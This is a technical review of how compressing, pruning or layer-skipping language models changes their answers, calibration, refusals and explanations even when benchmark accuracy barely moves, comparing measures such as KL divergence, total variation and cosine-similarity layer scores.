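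The researchers applied six quantization schemes, which store a model's numbers with fewer bits, to models from the Llama 2 and Yi families. Across seven tests, accuracy mostly stayed within 2 percentage points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. The 13.6% figure came with a 2.4-point loss of accuracy. The change was better hidden in a 4-bit version of Llama 2 13B, which lost 0.14 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, while 6.5% of its answers flipped.

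Gains and losses nearly balance because wrong answers change more often than right ones, which makes up for the fact that only some of those changes land on the right option. The original Llama 2 70B answered 63% of the MMLU questions correctly. One 4-bit version changed 5.0% of those right answers, or 3.2% of all questions. It also changed 13.2% of the wrong answers, or 4.9% of all questions, and about half of those changes landed on the right option. In total, 5.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong, but accuracy fell by only 0.8 points.

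Wrong answers change more easily because the model is less confident in them. Dutta and colleagues measured the gap in probability between the model's top two options, which averaged 0.76 when the original model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) found that answers changed mostly where the model had been uncertain.

Skipping layers had a similar effect. As Dutta and colleagues removed more of the last layers of Llama 2 13B, flips on MMLU rose almost linearly, even while accuracy held steady.

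Flips also appeared in longer answers. An 8-bit version of Cohere's Command R+ had the same accuracy as the original on GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems, but 12.4% of its answers flipped. A 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B stayed within a point of the original on MMLU, but GPT-4 rated its conversations 7.0 out of 10, compared with 7.4 for the original. In one conversation, the 4-bit model did not begin a story with the sentence the user had specified.

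Dutta and colleagues added random noise to the log-probabilities of Llama 2 13B to show how errors can cancel in perplexity. Perplexity stayed at 5.70, but the share of tokens in the text that the model ranked as most likely fell from 61% to 22%. The example exaggerates the problem, because perplexity could stay fixed only if the noisy probabilities did not have to sum to one. A real model's probabilities must sum to one, so that much noise would raise its perplexity.

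### Two models reading the same text

Dutta and colleagues found that flips rise with KL divergence, but did not establish how many changed decisions a given divergence implies. Felicio tried to measure this using 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion weights each. The copies covered nine kinds of modification: three ways of rounding the weights, three ways of setting some weights to zero, adding random noise to the weights, rounding the KV cache, and removing whole layers. Only the last two leave the weights unchanged; 110 copies had a rounded KV cache and 24 had layers removed.

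The five sets of text were math problems, exam questions, a mix of math problems with exam questions in Portuguese, Wikipedia passages that the model continued, and Wikipedia passages with their real continuations.

Once two freely generated answers diverge, comparing them position by position makes little sense. Felicio avoided this problem with *teacher forcing*, in which both models predict each token of the same text from the same preceding tokens. The text is either an answer generated by the original model or an existing text. If the altered copy predicts "no" where the text has "yes", the experimenter records a token flip, and the copy still gets "yes" as context for the next prediction.

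Let p(v) and q(v) be the probabilities that the original and the altered copy give to token v at some position. Felicio computed three quantities, each averaged over all positions:

- *KL divergence:* the sum over all tokens v of p(v) × ln(p(v)/q(v)).
- *Total variation:* half the sum over all tokens v of |p(v) − q(v)|.
- *Flip rate:* 1 at a token flip and 0 elsewhere.

Total variation and KL grow at different rates. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If an altered copy gives them 0.6 and 0.4, total variation is 0.1 and KL is about 0.022. If the change is half as large, to 0.65 and 0.35, total variation halves to 0.05, but KL falls to about a quarter of its earlier value, or 0.0056.

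### Why flips grow with the square root of KL

Suppose a modification shifts every token's score by a small random amount of typical size ε. The margin at a position is ln p(first) − ln p(second), where "first" and "second" are the original model's two most likely tokens. The argument has three steps.

1. The margin changes by some amount Δg, which is proportional to ε. The top two tokens swap places if the margin shrinks by more than its original size.
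2. Let ρ be the share of positions per unit of margin near zero. A share ρ × |Δg| of positions then has a margin small enough to be at risk. About half of the shifts go in the direction that narrows the margin, so the flip rate is roughly ρ × (average |Δg|) / 2. It is therefore proportional to ε.
3. KL is zero when nothing changes and can't be negative, so it has its minimum at ε = 0. A smooth function grows with the square of the distance from such a minimum, so KL is proportional to ε².

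Since ε is proportional to the square root of KL, so is the flip rate:

flip rate ≈ κ × √KL

The number κ depends on the model and the text. Under this formula, quadrupling the KL doubles the number of flips. In Felicio's data, the fitted power averaged between 0.48 and 0.53 for the five sets of text, close to the predicted 0.5. The relation held up to a KL of about 0.25, above which flips rose faster.

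However, κ ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across the 54 combinations of model and text. A KL of 0.04, whose square root is 0.2, could therefore mean that anywhere from 2.6% to 11% of tokens flip.

Uneven KL across tokens accounted for 70% of this variation in flips per unit of √KL. The usual KL figure hides the unevenness because it is averaged over tokens before the square root is taken. For example, two texts of 100 tokens can both have an average KL of 0.01. In the first, every token has a KL of 0.01, so the square root at each token is 0.1. In the second, ten tokens have a KL of 0.1 and the rest have none, so the square roots average only about 0.03. If flips follow the square root at each token, the second text has less than a third as many. Felicio found that math answers resemble the second text, because the model is nearly certain of most tokens and a few account for most of the divergence.

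### Reading total variation as a flip rate

Total variation needs no square root, so averaging doesn't distort it this way. Felicio divided each copy's flip rate by its total variation and got a median ratio of 1.05, with 95% of the copies between 0.89 and 1.29. So at a total variation of 0.04, roughly 4% of tokens flip. The ratio was about 1.0 on math problems and 1.2 on real Wikipedia text.

A made-up example shows why the ratio can be close to one. Suppose a model always chooses between two tokens, and the probability of its favorite is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. A modification moves that probability by 0.04, up or down at random, so total variation is 0.04. The favorite is within 0.04 of a tie at 8% of positions, and half of the shifts there are downward, so 4% of tokens flip. Real models differ in two ways that roughly cancel. Near-ties are more common relative to larger margins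 than in the example, which adds flips, and the probabilities of tokens outside the top two also move, which adds total variation without changing the favorite.

The ratio stays near one because most of these modifications disturb the scores much as random noise would. A ratio near one isn't mathematically necessary. Felicio proves only that a token can't flip unless total variation at that position is at least half the probability gap between the top two tokens. The typical copy had just 16% of the flips this limit allows.

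The difference between the two measures matters most when comparing figures from separate reports. Felicio took all pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often each measure was lower for the copy with more flips.

| Copies compared | Wrong order by KL | Wrong order by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
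| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL is therefore a sound way to rank modifications of one model on one text, but much less reliable for comparing the size of changes across different models.

### Two preregistered tests

Felicio then wrote down five predictions before generating a new kind of text, Python programs that solve short tasks. The test used eight of the original 19 models.

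| Prediction | Models that met it |
|---|---|
| Flips grow with KL to a power between 0.46 and 0.58 | 8 of 8 |
| Flips divided by total variation fall between 0.76 and 1.29 | 8 of 8 |
| Every kind of modification stays within 5.5% of one shared KL curve | 0 of 8 |
| Total variation per unit of √KL, token by token, stays in its earlier range | 4 of 8 |
| The unevenness of KL across tokens predicts κ to within 15% | 3 of 8 |

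The allowed range for total variation was wide, but the measured ratios were all between 0.98 and 1.05. The third prediction was so strict that only 38% of the original combinations of model and text would have met it. Even so, some kinds of modification deviated from the shared KL curve by up to 43%. When Felicio repeated the comparison with total variation, the median deviation fell from 7.5% to 2.7%, but that analysis wasn't registered.

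The second test used three models from outside the study and four kinds of text. It also included compressed models that run on real low-precision software, because the main study had only simulated compression. The power stayed in its range in all 12 combinations of model and text, and 37 of the 38 real compressed models had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29.

Some of the criteria failed on code, where the typical ratio fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite, both below the registered minimum of 0.99. Felicio also used each model's results on one text to predict its flips on another. With total variation, the typical errors were 9.5% and 9.8% for two of the models and 15.6% for Mistral-Nemo, which exceeded the registered limit of 10%. With KL, the errors were between 34% and 53%.

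These results support using total variation as a rough guide to token flips, with an error of perhaps 10% on unfamiliar text. The support is weaker for frozen models. Both tests included copies with a rounded KV cache but none with missing layers.

### Removed layers depart from the pattern

Layer removal was also the only kind of modification that clearly departed from the pattern in Felicio's main study. It caused 5.5% fewer flips (95% interval 3% to 8%) than predicted by a KL curve fitted to the other kinds. Rounding the KV cache caused only 1.4% fewer flips than its curve predicted. Felicio's explanation is that layer removal changes the scores in a way that is less like random noise, and changes the margin between the top two tokens less for the same KL.

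A deviation of 5.5% would hardly matter in practice, but Khan and Tiwari (2026) found a far larger one in *Sirius-Tiamat*. Their model has 421 million weights and 28 layers. It reads a text and a question and gives a probability to each of several named options. On the kinds of question it was trained for, the median ratio of changed decisions to total variation was 0.92 when they rounded its weights and 0.07 when they deleted layers.

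Deleting layers had changed the model's confidence much more than its choices. With the top eight layers gone, differences in the leading option's margin shrank to about a tenth of their former size, but the same option usually still led. Total variation includes all of this loss of confidence, even when the choice stays the same.

The loss of confidence is also a change in behavior. Removing six layers changed only 0.9% of decisions on familiar kinds of question, but the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 5.9 to 39.2 percentage points. A team that counted only changed decisions would have missed this. Dividing all the scores by one fitted number before the softmax reduced the gap to 3.6 points, without any labeled answers.

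The number of changed decisions also depended on the questions. On 800 questions from public tests unlike the model's training data, removing the same six layers changed 9.1% of decisions. Before the removal, 59% of the model's answers to these questions were already close to a tie, compared with 4% of its answers to the familiar ones.

Khan and Tiwari's model picks from a short list instead of writing text, so the ratio of 0.07 may not hold for chatbots. It does show that flips and total variation can be far from equal under an intervention that doesn't change the weights.

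### Total variation in speculative decoding

Total variation has an exact meaning in *speculative decoding*, a method for generating text faster. A faster draft model proposes several tokens, and the full model checks them all in one pass. The full model accepts a proposed token v with probability min(1, p(v)/q(v)), where p(v) is the full model's probability for v and q(v) is the draft model's. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which p(v) > q(v), with probability proportional to p(v) − q(v). *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) proves that the resulting tokens follow the full model's distribution exactly.

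The draft proposes token v with probability q(v), so the overall chance of acceptance is

sum over v of q(v) × min(1, p(v)/q(v)) = sum over v of min(p(v), q(v)) = 1 − total variation

In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 against 0.6 and 0.4, the smaller values are 0.6 and 0.3. Their sum, 0.9, is the chance of acceptance, which equals 1 minus the total variation of 0.1.

The draft model can be an altered copy of the full model. An engineer who uses the copy only for drafting keeps the full model's output distribution, so the copy's errors slow generation instead of changing behavior.

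Many systems always choose the most likely token instead of sampling. In these systems, the full model accepts a proposed token only if it matches the full model's own most likely token, so every token flip is a rejection. The formula no longer applies exactly, but Felicio found that total variation still predicted the acceptance rate well. Its average error was 1.1–2.4% in vLLM, a program for running language models. KL predictions were off by 2.5–5.1% on math problems and by about 20% on code.

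Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, measure how faithful a compressed model is by its average acceptance rate. Their method needed 5 to 6 bits per weight to reach a rate of 0.99. Benchmark accuracy stayed within the normal variation between runs with as few as 3.3 bits per weight, so a compressed model can pass an accuracy test even when its output distribution doesn't match the original's.

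### Which changes matter

A flip rate counts a swap of "big" for "large" the same as a swap of "cannot" for "can". It also doesn't show whether the changes help or harm. Felicio compared two copies of Gemma-3-4B that had some of their weights set to zero by different rules. The copies had the same KL on math problems and nearly the same flip rate, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

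Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the number of changed answers from their direction:

new score = old score + V × (2f − 1) / N

Here N is the number of questions, V is the number of answer flips, and f is the share of those flips that are improvements. In the opening example, V is 120 and f is 0.5, so the score stays the same. If only 30 of the 120 flips were improvements, f would be 0.25 and the score would fall by 6 points.

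KL tracks V much better than it tracks f. Among 17 compressed copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that stayed close to the original, KL had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the number of changed answers and 0.00 with the average benchmark score. The second figure is uncertain with only 17 copies, but it gives no reason to choose among good copies by their KL. Across all 28 copies, including badly damaged ones, those with higher KL did tend to score lower.

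Token flips and answer flips also measure different things, and Felicio's ratio of 1.05 applies only to tokens. Qamar and colleagues compared a 4-bit version of Teuken-7B with the original on a test of everyday physical reasoning. Total variation between their next-token predictions was 0.56, but only 4.8% of answers flipped and accuracy fell by 0.2 points. The test picks an answer by comparing the likelihoods of a few candidates, so most changes in probability across a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens don't affect the result. Counting answer flips can also miss a change completely. On a yes-or-no reading test, two small models answered "true" to every question both before and after compression, so none of their answers flipped.

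### After the first changed token

Teacher forcing returns the altered model to the original model's text after every token, which doesn't happen in actual use. If 1% of tokens flip under teacher forcing and the flips are independent, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one flip.

*Precision on Demand* (2026) compared the answers that high-precision and low-precision versions of a small model freely generated for the same 150 problems. The answers diverged on every problem, and the median first difference was at token 2.

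Such a difference may affect only the wording, or it may lead to another conclusion. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) describes an experiment that set the KV cache entries for a single prompt word to zero in Qwen-3.5-4B. The experimenters did this on math problems where they had found a word that seemed to play no part in the solution. The reasoning changed substantially in 29.4% of the answers, and 23.0% reached a different final result. Of all the answers, 13.5% went from wrong to right and 4.6% from right to wrong. The entries stayed at zero throughout each answer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of one changed token.

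## Removing attention layers that look redundant

Engineers can make a model smaller and faster by permanently deleting some of its layers. Every token then passes through the same remaining layers, unlike in methods that choose which layers to skip for each token. Choosing which layers to delete is hard because testing every candidate on many tasks takes hours of computation. Engineers usually look instead for layers that barely change the residual stream, assuming that these layers contribute little.

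### Scoring a layer by how little it changes its input

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, called their version of this score *block influence*. If x is the vector that enters a block at some token and y is the vector that leaves it, then

block influence = 1 − average of (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

where |x| is the length of x and the average runs over all the tokens in some sample texts. The fraction is the *cosine similarity* of x and y, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Men and colleagues ran the model on unlabeled text, ranked its blocks by influence and deleted those at the bottom. The procedure involves no training, so the weights that remain stay frozen.

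Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, scored runs of consecutive blocks instead. They measured the angle between the vector entering the first block of a run and the vector leaving the last, and deleted the run with the smallest angle. They expected a deletion to be safe only where the residual stream changes slowly, and to do less harm late in the model, where fewer blocks follow. However, they found that the last block usually has to stay.

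A block's attention layer and feed-forward layer can differ greatly in importance. When Men and colleagues deleted the attention layer of Llama 2 7B's last block, perplexity rose only from 7.60 to 7.65, but it rose to 12.35 when they deleted the feed-forward layer. In *What Matters in Transformers?*, He, Sun and colleagues (2024) scored the importance of the two kinds of layer separately, and attention layers mostly scored lower. Deleting an attention layer also saves memory by removing its share of the KV cache. In one test, deleting 12 of Mistral-7B's 32 attention layers shrank the cache from 16 GB to 10 GB.

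### Early results on accuracy

The first accuracy results suggested that models could do without many of their attention layers. The table gives the average scores that He and colleagues reported on eight multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Intact | Without 8 attention layers | Without 8 feed-forward layers | Without 8 whole blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 68.2 | 68.1 | 61.9 | 60.7 |
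| Mistral-7B | 70.3 | 69.8 | 53.4 | 58.6 |

This tolerance had a limit. Llama-3-8B averaged 67.6 intact and 65.8 without 12 of its 32 attention layers, but only 55.4 without 16. Gromov and colleagues found a similarly sharp drop when they deleted whole blocks. Llama 2 70B kept most of its accuracy on the MMLU exam until it had lost 40–50% of its blocks, then fell to chance. But its scores on GSM8K math problems and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell as soon as they deleted any blocks.

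Average scores hid much larger losses on some tests. Men and colleagues deleted blocks containing 27% of Llama 2 7B's weights, and the model kept 86% of its average score across 13 tests. Its score fell only from 45.4 to 44.0 on MMLU, but it fell from 19.4 to 0.7 on XSum, where the model has to write a summary.

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, later found the same split after deleting only attention layers. Without eight of them, Mistral-7B-Instruct averaged 69.8 on five multiple-choice tests, slightly above the intact model's 69.3, but its average on five tests that require written answers fell from 22.3 to 13.2. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 48.4% to 36.2%, and it lost nearly all of its already weak ability to write code. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct still solved a simple word problem with four attention layers removed, but with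 eight removed it broke off after a few words and produced a long string of meaningless digits.

Part of the explanation is that most changes in a model's probabilities don't change its answers on a multiple-choice test, while in a written answer one changed word can alter everything after it. Softmax also contributes because it turns differences between scores into ratios between probabilities. Two sets of scores can therefore have a cosine similarity close to 1 and still give quite different probabilities.

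### Small angles with large effects

A useful layer can look redundant. Suppose the state entering a layer has length 100, and the layer adds a vector of length 5 at a right angle to it. The new state has length √(100² + 5²), or about 100.12. The cosine similarity of the two states is 100/100.12, or about 0.9988, so the layer has a score of only 0.0012 and is a strong candidate for deletion.

Suppose a neuron in a later block depends only on how far the state extends in the direction of the added vector, and switches on above 3 units. With the layer in place, the state extends 5 units, so the neuron is on. Removing the layer reduces this to 0, which turns off the neuron and anything that depends on it. Normalization doesn't change this result, because it divides both states by almost the same number.

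The score is so low because it grows with the square of the change. If the state has length h and the layer adds a perpendicular vector of length d, the score is approximately d²/(2h²) when d is much smaller than h. A 5% change therefore gives a score of about 0.1%.

Averaging over tokens can also hide a layer's effect. A layer that turns the state by 90 degrees at one token in 1,000 and does nothing at the rest has an average score of 0.001, even if the model starts to refuse at that token. The score also doesn't measure changes in length. A layer that doubles the state's length without turning it scores exactly 0, although everything later blocks add then counts for about half as much.

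### How well cosine similarity predicts damage

*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) proves that deleting the layer with the lowest score can turn a transformer that gets every item right into one that gets every item wrong. The paper shows how to build such a transformer for any labeled dataset without duplicate inputs, with that layer's score set to any number above zero. The layer makes only a small change, but later layers amplify it. Other layers score higher because they make large changes in directions that don't affect the answer. No score above zero is therefore low enough to guarantee that a layer is safe to delete, but the proof can't show how often trained models behave this way.

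Hinostroza and colleagues deleted the 28 middle blocks of three trained models one at a time and measured the loss of accuracy on ten datasets. The correlation between a block's score, which is based on cosine similarity, and the effect of deleting it was moderate in Pythia (0.46 in absolute value), weak in Mistral (0.23) and weaker still in OLMo (0.15). Block 16 of OLMo had a very low score, but deleting it cut accuracy by 66% on average. Cosine similarity ranked blocks incorrectly in 93.8% of cases by a strict standard that counts being off by one place as an error. When the researchers ignored small errors, 53.6% of the ranks were still wrong.

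The damage also depended on the task. Deleting block 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on a math dataset and about 1% on a coding dataset. These results suggest that cosine scores were similar across datasets because the score is insensitive to the task, not because redundancy is a fixed property of a layer. According to *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), a study of vision models, Kim and colleagues also found that which layers of Llama and Qwen appear redundant can change substantially with the objective used to identify them.

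Hinostroza and colleagues propose a method that tests the model's accuracy with each layer deleted in turn, permanently removes the layer whose deletion reduced accuracy least, and repeats the process. Removing a quarter of Llama-3-8B lowered its average score on eight tests from 70.0 to 65.0 with their method and to 60.1 with cosine similarity.

Gromov and colleagues took the immediate fall in math and common-sense scores as initial evidence that deeper layers matter for reasoning. But when Hinostroza and colleagues chose which blocks to delete based on accuracy, Llama-3-8B lost little on GSM8K after two deletions and stayed above 75% on HellaSwag after losing 22% of its blocks. This weakens the earlier conclusion, because some of the damage probably came from deleting the wrong blocks.

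Cosine similarity still has advantages, as Hinostroza and colleagues acknowledge. Choosing layers with it took about 9 minutes, compared with 4.6 hours for their own method. Its average score also stayed near 60 when the sample data changed. Their method averaged 65.0 when the sample included questions from all eight tests, but 50.2 when the sample was general web text. Choosing by accuracy works well if the engineer knows what the model is for and tests that, but testing only exam questions gives no particular protection to refusals or calibration.

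### Centered kernel alignment

*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) is another common way to compare a layer's input with its output. It compares the relations between tokens instead of measuring the change at each token. One takes the states of many tokens before the layer, subtracts their average, and computes the dot product of every pair, then does the same for the states after the layer. In its simplest form, CKA is the cosine similarity between these two tables of dot products. It is close to 1 if tokens that were alike before the layer are still alike after it.

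If a layer rotated every state in the same way, all the dot products would stay the same and CKA would be exactly 1. This is useful for comparing two separately trained networks, whose internal directions need not match. But it is a serious weakness for deciding which layers to delete from a single model, because later blocks depend on particular directions, and deleting a layer that rotates the states could ruin their input.

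CKA is also less sensitive than cosine similarity to small additions. Suppose token states vary along one direction with a standard deviation of 100, and a layer adds an unrelated signal with a standard deviation of 5 in a new direction. CKA is then 1/√(1 + 0.05⁴), or about 0.999997.

*The Perplexity Trap*, a blog post from January 2026, reports the effects of deleting each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B in turn. Layer 11 had a very high CKA, 0.9999, and deleting it raised perplexity by only 0.74, less than deleting any other layer. But deleting it also reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 48% to 22%. The test used only 100 problems, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 5 points, but a fall of 26 points is much too large to be noise.

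Deleting any one of the five layers that mattered least for perplexity lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 17 to 28 points. Across all layers, the effect on perplexity was almost uncorrelated with the effect on math in both Llama and Mistral-7B. With only 32 layers per model, the experiment could have missed a modest correlation, but it doesn't support using perplexity to decide which layers can be removed without hurting math performance.

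### Calibration after deletion

In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) examined more than accuracy. They deleted up to 16 attention layers from each of five Mistral, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 8 billion weights, starting with the layers that had the lowest block influence. Their eight datasets covered science questions, yes-or-no questions about a passage, the sentiment of reviews and tweets, and whether one text follows from another.

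Removing up to eight attention layers lowered accuracy by less than 6 percentage points in most cases. When 16 were removed, several scores were no better than guessing. Mistral's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions, for example, fell from 83.6% to 50.1%.

Accuracy on the sentiment tests changed erratically. Llama-3 8B's accuracy on tweets rose from 52.0% to 62.4% after eight attention layers were removed, then fell to 39.8% after 12 were removed. Llama-2 7B stayed at 49% on one two-way sentiment test no matter how many layers were removed, but this doesn't show that the removal was harmless, because the intact model already scored no better than chance.

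To measure calibration, Tropeano and colleagues used *expected calibration error*. They sorted a model's answers into ten groups by confidence, from 0–10% up to 90–100%, and compared each group's accuracy with its average confidence:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 95% confidence, and 51 of them (85%) are right. It gives the other 40 with 65% confidence, and 26 of them (65%) are right. The calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by each group's share of the answers, is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. Now suppose that deleting some layers leaves every answer the same but lowers confidence from 95% to 65% in the first group and from 65% to 55% in the second. Accuracy is still 77%, but the calibration error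 rises to 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.16.

Tropeano and colleagues found that deleting attention layers worsened calibration in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. In 30 of the 40, calibration also fluctuated in ways that accuracy did not. The fluctuations appeared in every combination that involved sentiment or judging one text against another, but in only 5 of the 15 that involved science questions. The researchers suggest that answers of one or two tokens are more exposed to noise than longer answers, where errors can average out.

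Most cases where calibration didn't worsen involved Qwen models. Their calibration error shrank on the sentiment tests, possibly because confidence and accuracy fell together. A lower calibration error therefore doesn't always mean a better model.

### Faithfulness of explanations

Tropeano and colleagues also tested explanations of the models' answers. An explanation here is a ranking of the words in the input by how much they influenced the answer. The researchers produced these rankings with two standard tools, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which alter the input and record how the model's confidence responds. An explanation is *faithful* if the words it ranks highest really are the ones that drive the answer. They measured this in two ways:

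- *Comprehensiveness* is how much the model's confidence falls when one removes the top-ranked words. A higher value is better.
- *Sufficiency* is how much its confidence falls when one keeps only those words. A lower value is better.

Suppose a model is 90% confident that a film review is negative, and the explanation ranks "dull" as the most important word. If confidence drops to 40% when "dull" is removed, comprehensiveness is 0.50. If the model is still 85% confident when given only "dull", sufficiency is 0.05. Tropeano and colleagues averaged each measure over the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the input.

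Faithfulness sometimes fell sharply while accuracy barely changed. Removing eight attention layers from Llama-2 7B lowered its accuracy on the yes-or-no questions from 77.7% to 76.5%, but comprehensiveness under LIME fell from 0.28 to 0.11. Removing just one layer from Llama-3 8B cut comprehensiveness on the same questions from 0.38 to 0.09 and left accuracy at 82%. Removing three more brought comprehensiveness back to 0.34. Such an abrupt reversal may come as much from the explanation method as from the model.

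Across both tools, the explanations became less faithful in 67 of 80 combinations. The models' loss of confidence probably explains some of this. A model that starts at 60% confidence can lose less than one that starts at 90%, so comprehensiveness tends to shrink whenever a model becomes less confident overall. Tropeano and colleagues acknowledge this.

On a small sample, the highly ranked words matched human annotators' choices almost as well as before. An explanation could therefore still look reasonable to a reader when it no longer described the model accurately.

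### Which abilities small models lose first

In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) deleted whole blocks from four instruction-tuned models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights, again choosing the blocks with the lowest block influence. The table gives *retention*, the altered model's score divided by the original's.

| Model | Blocks deleted | Function calling | Math | Instruction following | Refusal score | Refusal score, corrected for chance |
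|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.64 |

Function calling means writing a request to another program with the right function name and arguments. Many of the requests failed because a program couldn't parse them. Llama produced a parseable request for only 6% of the prompts, and Qwen for none. Instruction following, which the researchers tested with requirements that software can check, declined less, but very unevenly.

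The refusal score looks robust until one corrects it for chance. It is the average of two rates, the share of 100 unsafe prompts that the model refuses and the share of 100 harmless prompts that it answers. A model that refuses everything scores 0.5, and so does one that refuses nothing, although neither can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Dhoka and colleagues therefore also computed

corrected retention = (new score − c) / (original score − c)

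where c is the score that a model can get by chance. It is 0.5 for refusals and 0 for function calling, math and instruction following, where a guess almost never succeeds. Qwen's refusal score fell from 0.73 to about 0.584. It kept 80% of its raw score but only 0.084/0.23, or 37%, of its advantage over chance.

The same correction matters for MMLU's multiple-choice questions, where c is 0.25. Llama kept 76% of its raw score, but the intact model had scored only 0.32, so the altered model scored about 0.24, which is no better than guessing.

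Combining the two refusal rates also hid how far refusals of unsafe prompts had fallen. The four intact models refused between 66% and 97% of unsafe prompts, and the altered ones between 29% and 51%. Before the deletion, Qwen refused 97% of unsafe prompts, the highest rate, but also 51% of harmless ones. Afterwards it refused at most 51% of unsafe prompts, but its combined score didn't fall further because it also answered many more harmless prompts.

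Dhoka and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it had one of 27 stock phrases at or near its start. They did not judge whether the other responses were harmful, so the refusal figures don't show how dangerous the altered models were. Models this badly damaged may have answered some of the unsafe prompts with useless text.

A short round of fine-tuning restored much of what the models had lost, with math recovering least, but a fine-tuned model is no longer frozen.

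The damage might well be smaller in larger models. Dhoka and colleagues did not test larger models, and they deliberately deleted enough blocks to cause clear damage. After losing only one block, Llama kept at least 75% of every ability except math, where it kept 35%. One block is also about 6% of a model with 16 blocks, but only about 1% of a model with 80. Gromov and colleagues found that larger and deeper models generally tolerated deletion better. They suggest that deeper models have more layers to spare, or that small models have less redundancy because they were trained for longer relative to their size.

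Results for attention layers show the same pattern. When He and colleagues deleted half of them, Llama-3-8B's average score fell from 67.6 to 55.4, while Llama-3-70B's fell only from 75.1 to 73.3. But those averages come from tests in which the model picks from given answers, and deletion harms performance on such tests least. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which is several times as large as Dhoka and colleagues' models, also lost much of its ability in math and code while its multiple-choice scores held steady. Larger models may therefore lose abilities in the same order, even if the size of the losses differs.

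## Skipping layers token by token

Deleting a layer removes it for every token, including tokens that depend on it. Some newer systems instead use a small network, called a *router*, to choose whether to run a block for each token based on that token's current state. Engineers train the router and a few other added parts while keeping the original weights frozen.

Some routers choose once for a whole sequence. The routers in *Dr.LLM* (2025) choose this way whether to skip, run or repeat each block of a frozen model, and they were trained on only 4,000 examples.

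### Routers, adapters and stored keys

Luo, Wang and Yan (2025), in *Adaptive Layer-skipping in Pre-trained LLMs*, describe a system called FlexiDepth. In their main version, the first 16 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 32 blocks always run, and each of the last 16 has a router. The router turns a token's state x into a number g between 0 and 1, called the gate. If g is above a fixed threshold, the token goes through the block. Otherwise it goes through an *adapter*, a feed-forward network with one sixteenth of the original's inner width. Leaving out normalization, the two paths are

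block: x_next = x + attention(x) + g × feed-forward(x + attention(x))

adapter: x_next = x + (1 − g) × adapter(x)

The adapter partly makes up for the missing update, so later blocks receive a state closer to what they normally get. Without adapters, the model kept only 28.1% of its average score on six tests. The factor g lets training adjust the router, but it also shrinks the feed-forward output of blocks that do run.

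When a token skips a layer, FlexiDepth still computes its key and value to avoid a gap in the KV cache, but omits the query, the attention step and the feed-forward part. When Luo and colleagues left out skipped tokens' keys and values too, accuracy on GSM8K math problems fell from 65.7% to 36.6%. The stored keys and values can still differ from the original model's, because FlexiDepth computes them from states that earlier skips may have changed.

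Training teaches the router and adapters to predict the next token in Tulu-v2, a collection of 326,000 dialogues, with a penalty proportional to the square of the sum of a token's gates. Because the sum is squared, lowering it by one reduces the penalty more for tokens that use many blocks. For example, going from 12 to 11 lowers the square by 23, but going from 4 to 3 lowers it by only 7. The trained model used about 22 layers per token to copy a paragraph and 30 to continue one.

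*DiffSkip* (Luo, Wang and Yan, 2025) describes a related system that skips only feed-forward parts. Attention always runs, so every token has a key and value without extra work. The router's input is the change attention has just made to the token's state. This change tends to point in a similar direction to the change the feed-forward part would make, so the router can estimate the feed-forward part's effect without running it.

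### What standard tests showed

With eight layers skipped, FlexiDepth kept 100.7% of the original model's average score. Deleting eight fixed layers with the ShortGPT method left 32.0%. However, FlexiDepth's average combines results from several versions of the model. Luo and colleagues trained them with different penalties and, for each test, used the one that skipped about eight layers. Despite the high average, accuracy on the MMLU exam fell from 67.3% to 61.6%, while the score on a coding test rose from 29.9% to 34.1%.

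DiffSkip kept 91.3% of the average score with eight feed-forward parts skipped. It kept 96.6% on tests with single-token answers and 86.0% on tests with longer answers. Deleting attention layers produced the same pattern, but with a larger gap.

Neither system generated text faster on ordinary hardware, because different tokens in a batch take different paths. *AVERT* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained a version of FlexiDepth that ran 89% of its layers on average. This version was 1.9% slower than the same model forced to run every layer.

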